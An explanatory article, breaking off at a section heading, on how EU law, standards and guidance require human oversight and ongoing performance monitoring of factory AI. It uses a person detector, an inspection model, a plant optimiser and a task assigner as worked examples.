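# Human oversight and continuous performance monitoring of AI in factories: what regulations and standards require

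## What does AI do in a factory, and what kinds of rule apply to it?

Artificial intelligence in manufacturing mostly means machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples, whereas older automation follows rules written by an engineer. Factories use it to inspect parts, predict when a machine will fail, adjust process settings, detect people near machinery and schedule work. Some of these systems only display recommendations, but others open valves or stop robots, and a wrong output can spoil a batch or injure somebody. In response, lawmakers and standards bodies have set two requirements that recur in otherwise very different documents. The first is human oversight, which means people must be able to understand, override or stop the system. The second is continuous monitoring, which means somebody must keep checking after installation that the system still performs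 as well as it did when it was new.

Most European manufacturers used no AI in 2024, the latest year with detailed figures. Survey data in the OECD's *AI in manufacturing* show that 11% of EU manufacturers with at least ten employees used it that year, up from 7% in 2021. Use was much higher among pharmaceutical companies (26%) and electronics makers (25%) than among food processors (7%), and only 2.8% of manufacturers used AI to improve production processes. These shares have probably risen since, because adoption across all sectors rose from 13% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*.

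### The layers of a factory's control system

Factory AI is usually part of, or works alongside, operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines OT broadly to include any programmable system that interacts with the physical environment or manages devices that do.

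Engineers commonly sort this equipment into levels using the Purdue model, which dates from the early 1990s. Mathezer's *The Purdue Model* describes the equipment at each level. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and counterparts in six other countries, adds examples of AI at each level.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI |
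|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, motors, valves | Mainly a source of data for models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run a machine or cell | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or help hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens, alarm servers and control systems for one line or process | Models that alert operators to early signs of equipment trouble |
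| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past readings), systems that manage production | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers, email, personnel systems | Language models, workflow planning, analysis of exported OT data |

Levels 0 to 3 are OT, and the two levels above them are office IT. Devices at lower levels generally have more direct access to the physical process, as Mathezer notes, and fewer built-in security features. People also tend to have less time to react at lower levels. A poor production plan at level 4 may sit in a planner's inbox for a morning, while a wrong command at level 1 reaches a motor almost at once.

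Critics point out that the model was not designed for cybersecurity and that the complete separation it once assumed between factory and office networks is now rare. A single AI system can also span several levels, with a camera on the line, a model on the supplier's cloud server and a result sent back to a PLC. Sorting equipment by function is still useful because it shows what a wrong output would affect.

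### Four example systems

The **person detector** is a camera model that stops or slows a robot when someone comes near. Factories have long separated people from dangerous robots with fences, or with light barriers that halt the machine when anything breaks the beam. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) argues that such measures often restrict autonomous machines too much, which makes a trained model attractive. A prototype from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, distinguishes people from other moving objects such as automated carts, so the robot can slow down for a person but keep working when a cart passes. The camera belongs to level 0 and the stop command to level 1. A false alarm reduces production slightly, but if the model misses a person, that person may be killed.

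The **inspection model** rejects defective parts. In a car maker's press shop, dust and oil on freshly formed sheet metal look much like very fine cracks, and BMW Group's *Fast, efficient, reliable* describes a camera AI that deals with these false defects. AI can also replace hand-written inspection rules, which are laborious when products vary. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *AI Quality Vision* reports that a finished car leaves the line at BMW's Regensburg plant every 57 seconds in one of thousands of configurations, and that under the older method somebody had to write, test and maintain new rules for each new configuration. Inspection typically belongs to level 2. A missed crack in a trim panel leads to a complaint, but one in a brake component could cause a crash.

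The **optimiser** writes settings to a process controller. One runs at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control software had not managed the job. A reinforcement-learning model, which improves by trial and error against a score, now does it. The engineers trained the model on a simulator of the plant. It acts at level 2, through the plant's distributed control system (DCS), the network of controllers and operator screens that runs a continuous process.

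The **task assigner** distributes work among people. The OECD lists software that allocates jobs to machines or dispatches automated vehicles to cut total production time or idle time. Applied to a workforce, the same kind of calculation determines who does the heavy lifting and who gets the next job. The task assigner runs at level 3 or above and can harm workers through pace, strain and unfair treatment. Because it moves no machinery, a fence or a stop button does not prevent these harms.

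### In the loop and on the loop

Human oversight comes in two arrangements, and the ENEOS optimiser went through both. With a human in the loop, the AI's output takes effect only after a person approves it. For six months the optimiser at Yokkaichi only proposed valve settings, and operators reviewed each proposal and entered the ones they accepted into the DCS by hand.

With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Yokogawa's model set the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and Control Global reports that nobody had to take over. An improved version followed in April. Yokogawa (2023) announced that its customer ENEOS had formally adopted the system after almost a year of further running. It has stayed in routine use since. These accounts come from the supplier, its customer and supplier-sponsored coverage. They are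 good evidence of how the arrangement works, but weaker evidence for the 40% steam saving the companies report.

The Yokkaichi plant had safeguards besides its operators. Fixed rules limited what the model could do to the valves, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that force a process into a safe state) stayed active whatever the model did. Stopping the AI returned the column to normal DCS control. A manager quoted in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* remembers several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were apparently unsure whether they had the authority to stop it, although they had the means.

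An approval step does not suit every system. If a person had to confirm each stop command from the person detector, the robot would hit someone before the confirmation came. Staff have to oversee that system when they decide whether the cell may run, when they test the detector, and when they restart the robot after a stop. One system can also combine arrangements. If a worker re-examines every part the inspection model rejects, but parts that pass go straight to the next station, there is a human in the loop only for rejections, and nobody catches the cracks the model misses. A shift supervisor is in the loop when approving the task assigner's roster each morning, and on the loop when watching it hand out jobs minute by minute. The CISA guide advises limiting AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop.

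### Drift

A trained model can become less accurate over time, even if nobody changes it, because the data or the process changes. This is called drift. Suppose the press shop switches to a new steel supplier, whose sheets have a slightly different film of oil. The inspection model was trained only on images of the old steel, so it may now classify harmless streaks as cracks. Staff will soon notice this because the reject bin fills up. The new steel may also crack in a finer pattern that the training images don't show. The model then passes bad parts while the reject rate stays flat or even falls, so the factory's daily figures can look better than before.

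Not every change causes drift. According to Control Global, the ENEOS model handled seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C and daily changes in feedstock. Drift also differs from an update, such as the improved model ENEOS put into service in April 2022, because an update is made on a date someone chooses and can be tested first. Drift has no known date, and a factory finds it only by comparing the model's current inputs and errors with earlier ones.

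### Law, standards and guidance

A factory that wants to install the person detector will come across laws, harmonised standards, other voluntary standards and official guidance. Only the laws automatically bind everyone, although all four look similar, with numbered clauses and many requirements.

The two most important EU laws are the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which covers AI systems in general, and the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which covers machines. The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* explains that a regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive must be implemented through national legislation. The Machinery Regulation sets essential health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone may sell it, and leaves most of the technical detail to standards.

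The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or AI Omnibus, amended both laws and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risk in Europe. A safety function, such as stopping the robot, is meant to prevent or reduce risk to people. The Omnibus's recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude AI intended solely for performance optimisation, automation or quality control unrelated to safety. This distinction separates the person detector from an optimiser that only saves steam, and it is a major factor in deciding whether a system is high-risk, the AI Act's category with the strictest duties short of a ban.

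A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) develops at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, authorities presume that a product made to it meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Following the standard is voluntary, and the European Commission's *Harmonised standards* states that manufacturers may choose another technical solution. They must then show with their own evidence that their solution meets the law, which is usually more work.

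Following a standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", as the European Commission puts it in a draft request for machinery standards. *Presumption of conformity*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, warns that even a standard cited in the Official Journal may not cover every requirement. If a cited standard does not address machine learning, a robot maker who follows it must therefore still show separately that the person detector is safe. Standards for high-risk AI are late, which the European Union gives as one reason for the Omnibus.

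Other voluntary standards, including many international ones, carry no such presumption, even if engineers use them widely. Official guidance has even less legal force. The CISA guide ends with a disclaimer that it imposes no requirements and is entirely voluntary.

Voluntary texts can still become binding. A legislature or regulator can make one compulsory by naming it in a rule, or can require something short of full compliance. After the ransomware attack on the American operator Colonial Pipeline, the US Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to compare their practices with its existing guidelines and report the gaps, but the guidelines themselves remained voluntary, as Mathezer recounts. A contract can also make a standard binding. If a factory's purchase agreement requires the AI supplier to meet a named cybersecurity standard, the factory can sue the supplier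 for failing to meet it. A government inspector generally has no power to enforce that clause, and an injured worker may have no claim under it.

### The parties

A robot cell usually involves several organisations. A machine builder makes the robot, an AI supplier (the "provider" under the AI Act) delivers the AI model for the camera, and an integrator combines the robot, camera and controller into a working installation. Under EU machinery law, machines that work together as a unit count as one machine, so the integrator often becomes the legal manufacturer of the whole installation. The manufacturer must compile the technical documentation, carry out the conformity assessment (the procedure that shows, before sale, that a product meets the law) and affix the CE marking.

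For some categories of machinery, an outside organisation called a notified body must take part in that assessment. National authorities designate notified bodies and also enforce the rules on products on the market and workplace conditions. The factory operator, which the AI Act calls the deployer, runs the cell and employs the people who work beside it.

One company can hold more than one of these roles. A factory that trains its own inspection model is both provider and deployer, though the OECD found that fewer than 2% of EU manufacturers developed AI in-house in 2024, while about 6% used off-the-shelf commercial products. Monitoring is more complicated when, as is usual, the roles are split between companies. In the press-shop example, the factory knows that it has changed its steel supplier, but perhaps only the AI supplier knows how to retrain the model. To deal with this at Yokkaichi,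 plant staff sent operating data to Yokogawa, whose engineers commented on it every day.

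## Which factory AI systems does EU law treat as high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery, lifts and pressure equipment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include managing workers. Of the four example systems, the person detector will normally be high-risk because it protects people from a machine, and the task assigner will be if it evaluates workers by their behaviour. The inspection model is usually not high-risk. The optimiser's status depends on what happens when it fails and on which product law covers the equipment it controls.

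Under the AI Omnibus, AI in machines, such as a person detector on a robot, can still be high-risk, but the AI Act's detailed duties no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028.

### What counts as a safety component

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk only if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the listed EU laws, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment for the product, usually by a notified body.

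The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote the definition of a safety component. Under the new Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. Whether a component has a safety function depends on its intended purpose.

There is therefore a purpose test and a failure test. Providers largely control the result of the purpose test, because it depends on the intended purpose they state in their instructions, technical documentation and sales material. However, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that a disclaimer ruling out high-risk uses will not help a provider whose marketing encourages them. Providers have less scope to influence the failure test through wording, because it depends on how the product behaves when the AI goes wrong.

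Under Article 6(1a), also new, a system is not a safety component if it is used only for user assistance, service efficiency, convenience, or non-safety optimisation, automation or quality control. These purposes cover much of the AI in a typical factory. Under Article 6(1b), however, a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contrasts an industrial system that optimises energy use, and merely wastes energy when it fails, with one that detects dangerous overheating and shuts the equipment down.

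Article 6(1a) and (1b) don't quite match the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14). The definition covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. For example, a faulty optimiser could wreck a compressor in a room that nobody enters. The definition seems to include that optimiser, but Article 6(1a) seems to exclude it, and Article 6(1b) does not reverse that exclusion. The optimiser is probably not a safety component, but the text can also be read the other way.

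The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the failure test in more detail. The European Commission published them for consultation in May 2026, before the Omnibus became law. They therefore interpret the older definition, which already contained the same failure test. Failure includes wrong or late outputs, loss of function and drift. The danger must be more than theoretical, and a purely financial loss doesn't count. One example is an AI that improves combustion efficiency in a household gas appliance. The AI is a safety component if the appliance is designed so that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, even though saving energy is not a safety function.

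The guidelines also treat some maintenance forecasting as a safety function. A model that checks whether a robot's brakes are wearing out serves a safety function if worn brakes could hurt somebody, but a model that predicts when a conveyor motor will need replacing, to avoid downtime, generally does not.

### The person detector, the inspection model and the optimiser

The person detector is the easiest to classify because the Commission's list of safety components includes a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop or a lower speed. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) states in CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’* that the Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for machinery that uses AI in safety-related functions. However, the regulation refers to "self-evolving behaviour" without defining it, so a supplier might argue that a model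 which stopped learning before delivery does not evolve. If that argument succeeded, the detector could fail to meet the second condition, outside assessment, even though it is plainly a safety component.

A manufacturer cannot avoid high-risk status by choosing an easier assessment procedure. For some machines, the Machinery Regulation lets manufacturers assess their own product if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission considers AI safety components in those machines high-risk too, because the law singles out the machines for closer scrutiny. High-risk status does not require a manufacturer to hire a notified body where the product law offers another option.

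The inspection model is not high-risk when it checks trim panels, because it looks for defects and quality control is on the list of exclusions. Brake components are a harder case, because a missed crack could kill a driver. However, the guidelines assess danger in the context of the product that contains the AI. That product is the inspection station, not the car, and a missed crack does not make the station more dangerous to the people around it. An ordinary camera station is also unlikely to need a third-party assessment. The model is therefore probably not high-risk even when it inspects brakes, although Article 6(1b) is broad enough to support the opposite argument.

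The ENEOS optimiser would be harder to classify if it and its butadiene column were in a European plant. The model is meant to improve efficiency, so it has no safety function. But butadiene is highly flammable, and a model that holds a valve in the wrong position could in principle flood the column or raise its pressure. If protections like the fixed limits and interlocks at Yokkaichi are independent of the model and fast enough, the worst realistic outcome is wasted steam and a spoiled batch.

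It is unclear whether an assessor may take those protections into account. The gas-appliance example suggests so, because the result depends on the design of the whole appliance. But the guidelines define endangerment as an increase in hazard, and a model that often pushes a column towards its limits makes the plant depend more often on its interlocks, which sometimes fail. The provider will need a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers trace how each possible model failure, such as a valve command that arrives ten seconds late, would affect the plant. The Commission names failure modes and system architecture as the key evidence for this test.

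Even an optimiser whose errors could be dangerous must be part of a regulated product to count as high-risk. A distillation column is more likely to count as pressure equipment than as machinery, and the guidelines mention AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown as a safety component of such equipment. But if a plant adds a model to its own control system years after buying the column, the model may not be a component of any product that the listed laws cover. An optimiser backed by independent interlocks is therefore probably not high-risk, while one whose errors nothing else would catch probably is, provided it is part of equipment that needs an outside assessment.

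Annex III also covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A factory that runs an optimiser on a power plant serving the local heating network would have to check separately whether the optimiser falls into that category.

### Software that manages workers

Point 4(b) of Annex III covers AI intended to make decisions about job terms, promotion or dismissal. It also covers AI that monitors or evaluates people's performance and behaviour, and AI that allocates tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Classification as high-risk under this point requires neither a machine nor a third-party assessment.

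Whether the task assigner is covered depends mainly on the data it uses. The European Commission's draft guidelines exclude software from point 4(b) if it assigns jobs based on who is available, nearest or holds a forklift permit, but include software that uses punctuality, ratings or past productivity. One of their examples is a scheduler that ranks workers on signals like these, gives the most important shifts to the highest ranked, and lowers the priority of anyone who declines a priority offer. The same product could therefore be high-risk or not depending on its settings. A task assigner that sends heavy lifting to any certified worker who is free is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it detects that one person stacks pallets faster than the others and sends that person more of them.

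Such a system is still high-risk if a supervisor approves the roster every morning. The Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what the system is for, and that oversight is a duty that comes with high-risk status. It also reads "decisions" as including those that a person formally takes while relying significantly on the AI's output. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts systems that perform only minor procedural or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. Scoring individual workers will usually be profiling.

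Point 4(b) does not cover AI used only for safety or software that alerts only the worker to a possible mistake. The person detector is therefore outside this category as long as the factory uses it only to protect people. If managers also used it to measure how long each worker spends away from the station, that use would be worker monitoring.

### Machinery's move to Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws that matter for Article 6(1) in two sections. For products covered by Section A, such as lifts and pressure equipment, the Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside the product law. Section B covers products such as cars and aircraft, for which lawmakers preferred to put AI requirements into the sector's own rules. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

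As a result, the AI Act's requirements on matters such as human oversight and accuracy no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Only a few of the Act's provisions still apply. Article 6(1) determines which systems are high-risk, the new Article 60a lets member states permit tests in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112 amend other laws and contain the transitional and review provisions. The articles on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI under an authority's supervision, will apply once the sector's own rules contain the high-risk requirements.

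The Commission must replace them by adopting delegated acts, which are rules it makes under a power granted by the European Parliament and the Council. These acts will add to the Machinery Regulation's essential health and safety requirements and must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament or the Council can block a draft within two months, or four if either asks for more time.

The acts must ensure that the relevant parts of the AI Act "are reflected". The European Union lists Section 2 of Chapter III, which covers risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It also lists Article 17 on quality management, Article 19 on keeping logs, Article 72 on post-market monitoring and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents. The level of protection must be "consistent" with the AI Act, so the Commission can adapt the wording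 to machines. EUROGIP concludes that the effect will depend on the precise content of the acts.

Until standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation exist, manufacturers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards to gain a presumption of conformity. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise manufacturers not to wait for either set of standards. Even without a published standard, manufacturers must carry out a risk assessment based on the current state of the art.

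### What is left for the factory operator

The list omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires companies that use a high-risk system (deployers) to follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. Article 2(2) prevents Article 26 from applying directly to high-risk AI in machinery, and the Commission has not been instructed to carry it over. On a literal reading, Article 4, which covers AI in general and obliges companies to support the AI literacy of staff who work with it, does not apply to these systems either.

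The omission is understandable because the Machinery Regulation mainly regulates what manufacturers put on the market, whereas separate EU legislation covers the safety of people at work. The main texts are Directive 89/391/EEC, the general framework for workplace safety, and Directive 2009/104/EC, on work equipment. According to an advisory opinion published by the European Union (2025), the 1989 directive has had a structural effect on workplace safety in the member states. Both directives set minimum requirements that apply whether or not a machine contains AI.

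Employers must assess the risks to their workers, including risks from the equipment they choose, and reduce them, if possible at the source. They must also choose suitable equipment and maintain it so that it stays safe for as long as people use it. Many of these duties resemble those in Article 26, some more closely than others.

| Article 26 of the AI Act | Closest duty in the workplace directives |
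|---|---|
| Use the system according to its instructions | Choose suitable equipment and give workers adequate information about it |
| Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it | Train workers when new equipment or technology arrives. Neither directive mentions authority to override an AI |
| Monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and inform the provider | Maintain the equipment and have competent people inspect it. Neither directive requires a report to the manufacturer |
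| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Keep the results of inspections |
| Inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work | Consult workers or their representatives when planning new technology |

Workplace law is stricter in one respect, because it requires consulting workers, which involves more than informing them. It is weakest on monitoring. Directive 2009/104/EC requires an inspection after installation if the equipment's safety depends on how it was installed, and periodic inspections if conditions of use could make it deteriorate dangerously. Inspectors know how to apply this to a worn cable or a bent guard. If new orange workwear made the person detector less accurate, an inspector could call that deterioration, but the directive was written for physical equipment and doesn't mention models or data.

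The delegated acts can close part of this gap indirectly. Since they must reflect the AI Act's rules on instructions and human oversight, they can require the robot's manufacturer to tell the factory who should oversee the detector and how often to test it. An employer who ignored those instructions would struggle to argue that its risk assessment was adequate. The factory's own legal duties would still come from national workplace law, which differs between countries and is enforced by labour inspectorates.

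From December 2027, a factory will have explicit AI Act duties when it deploys a high-risk AI system that assigns tasks, but not when it deploys a camera that keeps a robot from hitting people.

### The timetable and existing designs

| Date | What starts to apply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation | A robot cell with a person detector |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for Annex III uses | A task assigner that scores workers |
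| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for products in Section A | An optimiser that is a safety component of pressure equipment |
| By 2 August 2028 | The delegated acts for high-risk AI in machinery | The person detector again |

The original AI Act set the dates at August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for products. Lawmakers postponed them because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. The Commission's guidelines, due in February 2026, were also late. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another postponement, because the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

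Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus's recitals apply this rule to each type and model, so once one unit has lawfully reached the market, the provider can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A supplier that sells its first worker-scoring program in November 2027 could therefore still sell the same version in 2032.

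This rule fits machine learning poorly. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining a model on new data every few months, while leaving the rest of the software unchanged, counts as a significant change in design. A provider that wants to keep the exemption may therefore have a reason not to retrain a model, even if drift has made it less accurate.

It is also unclear how far the grace period helps machine builders. Article 111(2) limits the application of the AI Act, but the new requirements for a robot's person detector will be part of the Machinery Regulation. A new product rule normally applies to every unit sold after it takes effect, including units of an old design. Unless the delegated acts contain their own transitional rule, a robot maker may have to update its existing models to keep selling them after August 2028.

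### The dispute over the Omnibus

Parliament adopted the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The main argument for changing how machinery is regulated was that a company making, for example, a robot with a person detector would otherwise have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, which overlap on risk assessment, documentation and cybersecurity. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will now, in principle, avoid separate assessments of the AI component and the complete machine.

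In an ETUC statement republished by EAKL as *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026), unions reply that the AI Act already contained ways to prevent administrative duplication. The Commission's draft guidelines support them by describing how manufacturers can add AI risks to their existing risk and quality management systems and so avoid "any possible duplication of compliance efforts". IndustriAll Europe, which represents industrial workers, asked for evidence that the old arrangement placed a disproportionate burden on manufacturers. The Omnibus's recital on machinery gives no figures and states only that the two laws "might lead to overlaps". The move may still be justified, since complying with two laws can cost more than complying with one even when they allow shared paperwork, but its supporters did not show how much more.

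The unions also complain that the Omnibus leaves machinery temporarily without an equivalent set of AI rules before August 2028. ETUC leaders make this argument in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026). They give the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

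This objection is too strong. The AI Act's duties for lifts and toys don't start until August 2028 either, so the move to Section B did not cause the delay. The Machinery Regulation will also bring its own requirements for AI in safety functions in January 2027. The greater danger is that the delegated acts could be late or weak. On 2 August 2028 the AI Act will apply to a high-risk system in a lift without any further decision, whereas a forklift will be subject only to what the Commission has adopted by then. Borrowed standards would not solve this, as the ETUC leaders point out, because standards only explain how to meet requirements that the law already sets.

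They also fear that lawmakers will narrow the definition of a safety component further and exclude systems like the forklift's brake. Under the July 2026 definition, that brake is clearly a safety component because its purpose is to prevent collisions. The loss of the deployer's duties affects workplaces more. The ETUC wants a separate law on AI at work as part of a proposed Quality Jobs Act, and industriAll Europe reports that its demands include mandatory risk assessments before an employer starts using an AI system.

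## What must people be able to see, override and stop?

EU law contains two models of human oversight. In the AI Act's model, a person understands the system, judges its output and can reject it. In the Machinery Regulation's model, the machine protects people automatically, and somebody is available to stop or correct it. Neither law requires a person to approve every output of the four example systems before it takes effect, but both require that people can intervene.

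Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, will apply directly to a task assigner that scores workers and to an optimiser that is a high-risk safety component of pressure equipment. The person detector falls under the Machinery Regulation, which already has rules on stopping and supervision and must reflect Article 14 by August 2028.

### Article 14 clause by clause

Article 14 mainly regulates design. Its first paragraph, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to build high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. If an AI system that assigns tasks shows only the finished roster, even a diligent supervisor can't tell why one worker got all the heavy lifting.

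Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from foreseeable misuse, such as a manager using productivity scores meant for rosters to choose whom to dismiss. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and data quality. A provider therefore can't sell an inaccurate model and rely on the supervisor to correct it.

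Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them in, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the provider of a task-assignment system might include a button for returning to a manual roster, and might instruct supervisors to check any roster that gives someone heavy lifting three days in a row. The provider must identify both kinds of measure before sale, so the factory should not have to devise its own.

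Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies | The supervisor knows that the task assigner has no data on old injuries |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output | Training includes rosters with deliberate mistakes |
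| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The screen explains that a score compares a worker with others at the same station, not with the whole site |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The supervisor can write a roster by hand, swap two workers or cancel a published roster |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stopping the optimiser hands the valves back to ordinary control |

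Point (b) requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but not to show that they resist it. A warning in the manual might satisfy the wording without changing anyone's behaviour. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats this as a difficulty with Article 14 as a whole. Checklists are simple but may not reveal whether oversight works, while experiments with real overseers cost much more and their results depend on the setting.

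The verbs in point (d) differ mainly in timing. A supervisor disregards a proposed roster by not using it, overrides it by replacing it with another, and reverses it by undoing it after it has taken effect. Reversal is often impossible in a factory. A supervisor can cancel an unfair roster halfway through a shift, but can't undo a back strain that a worker suffered in the first hour.

Point (e) mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Whether stopping the AI is safe depends on the equipment around it. If someone stops the optimiser and the valves stay where the model last put them, the liquid in the column may keep rising. The Yokkaichi plant avoided this because stopping the AI returned the column to normal DCS control. For the person detector, the button has to stop the robot as well as the AI, because otherwise the robot would keep moving with nothing to protect the people near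 it.

The article requires human approval before action only in paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Lawmakers could have required similar approval for AI that manages workers or controls equipment, but chose not to.

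### Whom the factory must appoint

Even a well-designed override button is useless if people are afraid to press it. Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. As the previous section explained, this duty will apply to a high-risk task assigner but not directly to the person detector.

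Authority is probably the hardest of these to secure, as the telephone calls from operators at Yokkaichi suggest. It can also be missing in less obvious ways. If a supervisor must justify every roster change in writing but can accept the AI's version with one click, overriding the system is harder than agreeing with it. A factory that takes Article 26 seriously would state in advance who may stop the system, and that it will not discipline anyone for stopping it in good faith.

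Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to decide how they use their own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures. The Act sets no maximum number of systems or workers per overseer and no minimum time for reviewing a decision, so one supervisor could be responsible for the rosters of 40 people or 400. The requirement that overseers have "necessary support" gives an inspector some basis for objecting to the larger number.

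Whatever the individual overseer does, the factory must suspend use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Under Article 26(11), the factory must tell individual workers when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. This can improve oversight, because a worker may know that the data are wrong when the supervisor does not.

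The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions and does not regulate factories, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary (EDPS, 2025). It considers oversight during live operation potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. A factory supervisor has several hours to change a roster for the next morning, but only seconds to intervene if the task assigner hands out jobs minute by minute. In that case, the supervisor can realistically only look for patterns and correct them later.

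### The draft European standard

Article 14 contains no figures for reaction times or workloads, so a lot depends on the harmonised standard that will accompany it. The standard's numbering has changed, so older advice can be confusing. VDE, a German engineering association, describes the earlier plan for a single document, EN 18229-1, to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026 the draft of Part 1 was titled "Logging", as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows, and human oversight had moved to a separate draft, prEN 18229-3.

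DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards body's edition of that new draft, published on 7 August 2026 and open for comments until 7 October. The "pr" in the number marks a draft, which gives no presumption of conformity. According to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, the document is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and is not specific to any sector. It therefore has no rules specific to robot cells.

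The draft's list of contents, published by DIN, includes a clause on the "reaction timeframe" and another on cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has clauses on overloaded overseers, on limits to the residual risk when the deployer carries out the oversight, and on testing for automation bias. The testing clause could go further than Article 14(4)(b), which mentions only awareness of that bias.

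These categories suit factories better than a simple choice between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight. A quality engineer can review a sample of passed parts at the end of a shift. The optimiser can alert an operator when it approaches a valve limit. If the person detector misses someone half a second before impact, nobody can intervene in time, so the provider has to reduce that risk by other means.

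Until a final harmonised standard exists, providers have mostly official advice to go on. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a guideline with practical recommendations on human oversight. It still refers to Part 1 as the future oversight standard because it predates the change. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, among others, under a provision that the European Union amended in the Omnibus. None of this advice binds a factory, but a provider should have a good reason for ignoring it.

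### How the Machinery Regulation uses people

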